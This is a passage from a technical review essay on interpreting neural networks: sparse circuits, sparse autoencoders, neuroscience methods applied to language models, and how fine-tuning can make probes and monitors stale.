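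Mixture-of-experts language models provide evidence from much larger networks. *The Expert Strikes Back* tested how well a single neuron in each of 12 models could recognise each of 58 concepts, such as a part of speech or a type of code. Neurons inside experts generally did better than neurons in dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Neurons in OLMoE, which uses 1 billion parameters at a time, did better than those in a related dense model with 7 billion. Models that used a smaller fraction of their experts for each token tended to do better still.

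The comparison may exaggerate the difference. The researchers tested every layer of a dense model and kept the best result, but in the other models they tested every expert in every layer, which made a high score more likely to occur by chance. They also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it. Legal terms, for example, may be easier for a neuron to detect if the router has already filtered out most other text.

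They then asked a language model to write a one-sentence description of each expert, based on the text that activated it most. A second language model used the description to distinguish ten passages that had activated the expert from ten that had activated other experts. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 on F1, where 1 means every choice was right. Answering "yes" to all twenty would score 0.67, so 0.8 is good but not close to perfect.

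The researchers tested whether the descriptions predicted anything about the model's output by having a language model write new sentences for 30 OLMoE experts, then checking the sentences by hand. Each sentence contained a word that should activate the expert and another that the expert should promote. In most cases the expert being tested was the largest contributor to the second word, or among the top eight in its layer. But OLMoE uses only eight of the 64 experts in a layer for each token, so any active expert that promotes the word at all is in the top eight. The test mostly shows that the descriptions predict when the router will choose an expert. The researchers didn't remove the expert to see whether the prediction changed.

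Some researchers have tried to make mixture-of-experts models easier to interpret from the start. In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) kept most neurons in each expert inactive and sent tokens to the experts with the sparsest activity. They report much better interpretability on chess and language tasks, with performance comparable to dense models. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) describes a router that compares each token with a fixed reference point for each expert. In one example sentence, the router sent "film" to an expert on film words and "December" to one on months. This explains why a token goes to an expert, but not what the expert does with it.

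### Circuits in weight-sparse networks

Removing connections simplifies a network's wiring but doesn't necessarily make its units easier to understand. Räuker and colleagues cite one study in which the neurons left after compression were more interpretable, another in which pruning did not make single neurons more interpretable, and a third that found no clear benefit from sparse attention.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried a more extreme approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small language models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Each unit could then connect to only a few others, which made it less likely that one concept would be spread over many units.

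They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a piece of text. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it when they froze everything else at its average activity. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely harmed performance on the task.

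The quotation-mark circuit has just 12 nodes (neurons or individual channels) and 9 connections:

1. An early layer produces two signals, one for whether a token is an opening quotation mark and one for whether it is single or double.
2. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second signal to the end of the text, where the model uses it to choose the matching mark.

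The two neurons and two attention channels that do this have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so someone could examine all of them. More complicated circuits are harder to isolate. The main channels in a circuit for counting brackets have 283 connections, and the parts that the researchers left out of their explanation add another 1,217. The researchers spent about a day on each of the three circuits they explained in detail, which they had picked because they looked simple.

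### When a small circuit gives the wrong explanation

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment with models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two tasks, though the result was less consistent on a third. But the search also found circuits for a nonsensical task, in which the model had to follow a male name with "is" and a female name with "when" instead of the usual "he" and "she". About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95 per cent accuracy on this task, compared with about 10 for similar accuracy on the real one.

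Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the model should choose the pronoun that matches the first name. If the two people are always of opposite genders, the model can also succeed by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. Drori searched for circuits using only opposite-gender pairs, then tested them on sentences with two men or two women. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on these new sentences, but many of the circuits gave it a probability near zero, so they were using a different rule from the full model.

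Drori blames the search method, not sparse training. The search looks for any small set of nodes that gives the right answers, and nodes can behave differently once most of the network is removed. One node detected questions inside a circuit but not in the full model. Drori also set the removed nodes to zero instead of their average activity, which usually gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful to the full model. The results therefore don't prove that Gao and colleagues' circuits are wrong, but they do show that small size and good scores are not enough to establish that a circuit reflects how the full model works.

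### A prediction that worked

The explanation of the bracket-counting circuit has better support because it correctly predicted mistakes that the full model would make. The model has to decide whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. According to this explanation, the model detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the text so far and checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list.

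Here is an example with invented numbers. Each opening bracket counts as 1, every other token counts as 0, and the model chooses two closing brackets if the average is above 0.15:

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Closing brackets chosen | Correct number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short simple list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | 2 | 2 |
| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | 1 | 2 |
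| Simple list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | 2 | 1 |

The last two rows show the mistakes this method should produce, and Gao and colleagues found both. The full sparse model closed long nested lists with too few brackets, and it closed a simple list with too many when a comment contained a stray bracket. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists.

Predicting both mistakes from the circuit is much stronger evidence than the circuit's size. A label such as "the bracket module" would not have been enough to predict either one, and a circuit that existed only after pruning would probably not show how the whole model fails. The predictions also give engineers something to fix or test for. But this is only one case, and the circuit was chosen partly for its simplicity.

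### Explaining one weight at a time

Gao and colleagues chose tasks first and then looked for circuits. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) started with individual weights instead. They removed one weight, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write short rules to describe those places. One rule was that the weight matters at the Python words "import" and "from".

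To test a rule, they removed the weight everywhere and then restored it only where the rule applied. The share of the damage that this undid was

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored where the rule applies − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss)

If removing the weight raises the loss by 4 units, restoring it only where the rule applies must undo at least 3 of them, and restoring it only everywhere else must undo no more than 1. A rule also fails if it applies to more than half the text, because a very broad rule would otherwise pass easily.

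The table shows how many of the nonzero weights had rules that held up reliably on ten new samples of text:

| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model, trained on code | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model, trained on stories | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, trained on stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model trained on varied text | 0.4% |

Sparse training helped, particularly in the two story models, which have the same design. Still, at least 85 per cent of the nonzero weights in each sparse model had no reliable rule. Some of these weights may have a clear role that the rules could not express, because the rules described nearby words and not meaning. The percentages are also uncertain, because using a different language model could change the share of weights passing a less strict version of the test by up to 30 percentage points.

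Even a reliable rule is only a partial explanation, because it describes when a weight matters but not what the weight computes, as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim acknowledge. The rule is much more specific than the robot's "module for task B", but someone would still have to work out how the weight's effect combines with those of other weights to produce an answer.

### The cost of sparse weights

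Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. At a given size, a sparser model has smaller circuits but is less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect the method to produce, or fully explain, the most advanced models.

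It is less clear whether interpretable neurons in themselves reduce a network's performance. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) cites one study in which making neurons less specific to single features improved performance, and another that found a positive link between specificity and a model's capacity.

A sparse model might instead help researchers understand a dense one. Gao and colleagues took a trained dense model, then trained a sparse model together with connections that translated activity between the two. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to produce the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on the punctuation at the end of a line of code.

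Special training may not always be necessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that circuits made from an ordinary model's neurons were just as sparse as those made from the features of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a layer's activity into many features, few of which are active at once. Many researchers train a sparse autoencoder first because they assume the neurons are too muddled to use in circuits. If neuron circuits also predict how the whole model behaves on new text, ordinary models may offer some of the benefit of sparse training with much less computation.

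## Applying the methods of neuroscience to trained networks

Several methods for studying trained networks came from neuroscience. Ablation is modelled on brain lesion studies, localisers came from brain scanning, and sparse autoencoders grew out of a theory of vision. A method can work on networks even if they are very unlike brains, and researchers can test whether it does. Conclusions about brains are harder to transfer to networks. Some people with severe aphasia can still do arithmetic, which was a good reason to look for a similar separation between language and arithmetic in language models. Only experiments on the models could show that they had one.

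### From sparse coding to sparse autoencoders

Olshausen and Field's sparse coding rebuilt patches of images from a few patterns at a time. A sparse autoencoder does the same with the activity of a network's layer. It turns the activity h into a much longer list of feature values fᵢ, most of them zero, and uses them to build a reconstruction:

ĥ = b + Σ fᵢwᵢ

Here b is a constant, and wᵢ is the direction that feature i adds to the reconstruction for each unit of its value, as *From Weights to Features* (2026) explains. In the standard version, training minimises

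‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, which is large if the features leave out much of the original activity. The second is the sparsity penalty. Feature values can't be negative, so the penalty grows when many features are active or when a few are very active. Increasing λ makes the description shorter but the reconstruction less accurate.

Suppose two units have activities of 3 and 4. With one feature for each unit, the feature values add up to 7. A single feature with the direction (0.6, 0.8) gives the same reconstruction with a value of 5, so it has a lower penalty. Training therefore favours directions that the activity often takes. The directions must have the same length, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making wᵢ longer and fᵢ smaller. Some newer versions, including the one in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language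 Models* (2026), limit the number of active features instead of penalising their values.

A sparse autoencoder's training objective doesn't require its features to be ones the network uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) created artificial activity from known features. Three of the four leading designs they tested found only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, even though their reconstructions explained about 71 per cent of the variance.

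On real activity, autoencoders whose directions or activity patterns were constrained to random values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones for interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and for detecting concepts (0.69 against 0.72). They did slightly better at changing a model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). Among thousands of random directions, a few may respond to almost any concept by luck. These results show that good scores on the usual tests are weak evidence that trained features are real, though they don't prove that the features are meaningless.

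The features an autoencoder finds can also depend on its random starting weights. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that autoencoders can behave alike without finding the same features. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) matched features between autoencoders with different starting weights but could not compare the features' names, because over 90% of the sampled features had none.

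The evidence from 2025 was mixed too. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that ordinary linear probes, which read a concept from a weighted sum of a layer's activity, detected harmful requests better than probes that used autoencoder features. More encouragingly, *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved feature-based probes from a model with 70 million parameters to one with 160 million. The probes worked reasonably well on most datasets, which would be unlikely if the features were artifacts of one autoencoder.

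Even a reliable feature may be only one way to describe a network's activity. Some language models track their position in a line of text with features that each respond to a range of positions, like place cells. The same activity also forms a single curve, so someone who lists the features separately can miss that together they represent one quantity.

### Similar responses with different causes

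Polysemantic units and neurons with mixed selectivity can look the same when researchers record them one at a time. The whole population is often more informative in both cases, so methods that find directions in the population's activity are useful for both brains and networks.

Trained networks and brains may mix features for very different reasons. Superposition lets a network represent more features than it has units, whereas a neuron in the picture-and-rule task may respond to a combination because the task requires it, even if the brain has plenty of neurons. Units can also be polysemantic because nothing in training encourages each feature to align with a single unit.

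In a small network with a known set of features, an experimenter can test these explanations by adding units and training again. The units in the larger layer should become more specific if the original layer was too small, but some should keep responding to combinations if the task requires them. The test is less useful for a large language model, which might use the extra units to store more features. Nobody can run it on an animal, because that would mean repeating the animal's development with a larger cortex. Mixed responses in both systems are therefore not evidence that brains use superposition.

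### A microprocessor studied like a brain

Neuroscientists rarely know the right answer when they test a method on a brain. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore applied common neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely. It powered the Apple I, and a nearly identical version powered an Atari games console. They simulated all 3,510 of the chip's transistors, so they could record everything while it started up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

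| Method | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their wiring | Several types of transistor | All the transistors are physically the same type |
| Removing one transistor at a time | Some transistors seemed necessary for only one game | Transistors perform simple functions that are not specific to any game |
| Comparing activity with the brightness of the screen | A few transistors responded strongly to particular brightness levels | These transistors have no direct role in setting brightness |
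| Using one region's past activity to predict another's | Some correct connections, but none from the accumulator to the registers in Pitfall | The accumulator does affect the registers |
| Reducing all the activity to six dimensions | Some dimensions followed the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | These signals are real but explain little about how the chip computes |

Removing a transistor had no effect in 1,565 cases and stopped all three games in 1,560. Removing any one of the other 385 stopped some games but not others. One of these might be part of a circuit that adds numbers, which only Donkey Kong needed during start-up, but someone who knew nothing about the chip might call it a Donkey Kong transistor.

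The games were a poor choice of task because each one uses many operations. Jonas and Kording accept that lesions might have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Han and colleagues came closer to this in language models by using pairs of questions that differed in one important detail. The chip also has much less redundancy than a language model. In 44 per cent of cases, removing a single transistor stopped every game, whereas removing a random 1 per cent of a language model's units usually does little harm. Lesions can therefore exaggerate how specialised a chip's parts are and understate the importance of a network's parts.

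Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* offers a more optimistic reply: researchers could test each module of a chip separately to learn what it does, then use the wiring map to see how the modules work together. This might produce an explanation that would satisfy an engineer. But the method requires knowing what the modules are, and nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or even whether the brain has the same kind of hierarchy as a chip. Researchers who interpret language models have a similar problem, because the communities in a model's weights don't match its layers and its experts are not always single functional modules.

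Brown (2014) made an earlier version of the argument in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, also using an engineered device to argue that neuroscience needs theories of mechanism. Jonas and Kording make the more immediately practical recommendation that researchers test methods on systems with known answers before relying on them elsewhere. Korznikov and colleagues ran this kind of test with artificial activity, and most of the autoencoders failed it.

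Researchers can read every weight of a trained network and repeat any experiment exactly, which makes it much easier to test an explanation of how the network works. They can change a single internal value, keep everything else the same and see whether the output changes as predicted. The microprocessor study shows that this access is not enough to find an explanation, because Jonas and Kording had the same access to the chip.

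### A brain theory applied to language models

Global workspace theory is an influential account of conscious access, which means having information available for speech, reasoning and deliberate action. According to the theory, specialised processes in the brain mostly work separately and outside awareness. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared, limited-capacity workspace that sends it to many of these processes at once.

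Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models. They started with representations that a model could put into words. Their method, the Jacobian lens, first measures how small changes in a layer's activity h affect the final layer:

J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

The average covers many positions in 1,000 pieces of text and includes effects on later words as well as the next one. To read a layer, the researchers multiply its activity by J and then apply the model's usual final step, which turns activity into a score for each token. A high score means that the activity tends to make the model produce that word at some point, even if it doesn't in the current text. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the activity that a small number of these word directions can describe.

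In one test, the researchers gave a model the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the text nor the answer. When they replaced the spider direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step, similar swaps produced the predicted answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

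The J-space seems to affect a model's answers more than its share of the variance would suggest. Gurnee and colleagues used a separate method to find the intermediate concepts, then split each concept's representation into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part usually explained only 10 to 15 per cent of the variance. Swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61 per cent of trials, compared with 28 per cent for the outside part. The rate for the outside part fell to 6 per cent when the researchers stopped it from influencing the J-space.

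Other tasks did not depend on the J-space. When "Spanish" was swapped for "French" in the J-space, a model given a Spanish passage identified its language as French, and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language, but still continued the passage in Spanish. Suppressing the most active word directions severely reduced performance on multi-step questions but left most ordinary text prediction intact.

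These experiments show that one kind of representation has an unusually broad role, but they don't show that language models have a workspace like the brain's. Gurnee and colleagues did not find clearly separate specialised processors. A transformer also processes each token in one forward pass, without the feedback loops that sustain activity in the brain's proposed workspace.

Anthropic invited responses from outside researchers, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the brain theory. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), they welcome the finding but point out several differences between the J-space and the brain. The J-space can hold about 25 active word directions, while most estimates of human working memory are around three or four items. A later analysis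 suggested that these directions represent about six separate ideas. The J-space also shares all its units with the rest of the model's activity. Dehaene and Naccache think the brain probably has dedicated workspace neurons, although recordings from the prefrontal cortex hint that it may also use overlapping codes.

They also asked for evidence of ignition, the sudden, all-or-none change that the theory predicts when information enters the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model mixtures of two country names. Early layers reflected the proportions of the mixture. Later layers, starting a little over a third of the way through the model, tended to settle on one country.

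Butlin and colleagues, in the same collection, distinguish three claims: that some representations are widely accessible, that these representations form a single system, and that this system has the structure described by global workspace theory. They find strong evidence for the first claim but only suggestive evidence for the second. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from a different developer. He was not convinced of every detail and took no strong position on the comparison with the brain.

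In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness*, the consciousness researcher Erik Hoel argues that the test is close to circular, because the lens selects representations for their effect on words and the researchers then find that these representations support verbal report. He also questions whether the workspace occupies a distinct band of middle layers. The sharp boundaries that Gurnee and colleagues reported for Sonnet 4.5 did not appear in an informal analysis of several open models.

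Hoel's objection is strong against the results on verbal report, because the method makes those results likely in advance. It is weaker against the results on reasoning, since a direction could make a model more likely to say "spider" without the rest of the model using that direction to count legs. Separating automatic tasks from flexible ones is more difficult. Gurnee and colleagues suggest defining a task as automatic if it does not need the J-space, but that definition rules out finding an automatic task that needs it.

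The theory helped interpretability mainly by suggesting experiments. The swaps would still be good evidence about how these models reason even if the comparison with consciousness were wrong.

### What further training can change

An interpretation describes a model with a particular set of weights. Gurnee and colleagues found that post-training changed the contents of the J-space. Afterwards, concepts such as empathy or safety concerns appeared while the model was still reading a user's message. A model that keeps learning during use might change in similar ways after someone has interpreted it.

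Neuroscientists face this problem because of representational drift. In a 2021 study, Schoonover and colleagues recorded neurons in the olfactory cortex of mice for several weeks. On any one day, the activity differed between smells. But a classifier trained on the first day did little better than chance after 32 days, because the neurons' responses had gradually changed. Conditioning the mice to fear a smell did not stop the drift, although daily exposure to a smell slowed it.

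A network's representations don't drift while its weights are frozen. When researchers train it further, they know what data they used and can run the old and new versions on the same text. Drift in an animal may come from learning, from routine changes in synapses or from both, and nobody can restore an earlier version of its brain. Fine-tuning experiments can therefore show how an interpretation of a network might fail after further training, but they can't explain why animal representations drift.

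One possibility is that behaviour changes while the features stay the same. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) distinguishes fast suppression of behaviour from slow drift in representations. Its analysis includes a simplified model with fixed, perpendicular features, in which training changes only the output weights. After one small step of gradient descent, the scores for the next token in a given context change by

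c · π · (q − p)

Here π is how often the context appears in the new data, q is the new data's probabilities for the next token, p is the model's current probabilities, and c is a constant. The model's answers can change even though every feature stays the same. A probe would still detect the concept correctly, but someone who used the probe to predict the model's behaviour could be badly wrong.

A feature can also change direction. If a probe reads a feature at a strength of 1, and the feature's direction then turns by 60 degrees while its strength stays the same, the old probe reads only 0.5 (cos 60°). A monitor that raises an alarm at 0.7 would miss it. Retraining the probe would fix this, because the information is still there. When probes for code and language failed to transfer between the two models of different sizes, retraining them on the same features restored their performance.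 That experiment compared separate models rather than one model before and after training, but retraining the probe can test whether the information is still there in either case.

Training can also create activity that the old autoencoder can't describe. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) studied this in CLIP, a model that links images with text, using the fraction of variance unexplained:

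FVU = Σ ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activity. An FVU of 0 means a perfect reconstruction, and 1 means the autoencoder does no better than always giving the average. Ordinary fine-tuning changed the directions the model used, so the old autoencoder reconstructed its activity less accurately. A penalty on changes to the model's representations kept the FVU low, but the model still changed which features it used.

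Some of an autoencoder's features can remain reliable even when its reconstructions are poor. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) repeatedly trained models on model-generated text. In Gemma, the autoencoder's reconstructions changed most in the deeper layers, but its individual features' ability to identify concepts declined most clearly in the middle layer. Adapting the autoencoder undid much of this damage. The features' ability to identify concepts remained largely stable in the early layer and fluctuated without a clear trend in the late one.

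### Checking a model that keeps learning

A developer who relies on a probe to monitor a model should save the old version and a set of labelled examples before each update. No single check will catch every kind of change:

| Check after an update | What a large change suggests | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Run the old probe on labelled examples | The probe no longer reads the concept correctly | A changed link between the concept and behaviour |
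| Retrain the probe and compare it with the old one | If the new probe works better, the information has moved | Whether the model still uses the information |
| Measure the autoencoder's FVU | The activity has new directions | Changes among the directions it already knows |
| Compare each feature's value in the old and new models | The model uses the feature more or less than before | A change in what the feature means |
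| Remove or swap the feature | The feature has a different effect on behaviour | Effects that appear only on other inputs |

*From Weights to Features* uses the fourth check, averaging the size of each feature's change while keeping the autoencoder fixed. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) also keeps its autoencoder fixed, and argues that any change in the feature values must therefore come from the model. This is true, but it doesn't show that each feature still has its old meaning. If another concept moves into a feature's direction, the fixed autoencoder will activate the old feature for the new concept.

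A new autoencoder trained after each update might find different features even if the model had not changed. For a fair comparison, researchers also need to train two autoencoders on the old model from different starting weights and measure how much their features differ. Only a larger difference between the old and new models' features would be good evidence that the model itself changed.

Developers don't need to recheck everything equally often. If an update leaves all the weights before a certain layer unchanged, that layer's activity on any given text will be the same, and so will the reading of a probe there. PackNet's frozen weights and masks give a similar guarantee for old tasks. But in both cases the developer should still test the probe on the kinds of text the model now receives, since a probe can fail on unfamiliar text even if the model hasn't changed. If later layers have changed,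 the developer should also retest how the feature affects the model's answers.

Developers should first recheck probes that read from retrained layers, especially those for concepts related to the new training data and those that safety decisions depend on. They need to recalculate the Jacobian lens whenever any layer after the one it reads changes, because the Jacobian depends on all of those layers. Nanda found that ten prompts of 128 tokens seemed to be enough to calculate it, so developers could do this often. Checking whether a swap still has the predicted effect would take longer, but it tests whether the representation still influences the model's behaviour in the same way, which matters most for monitoring.
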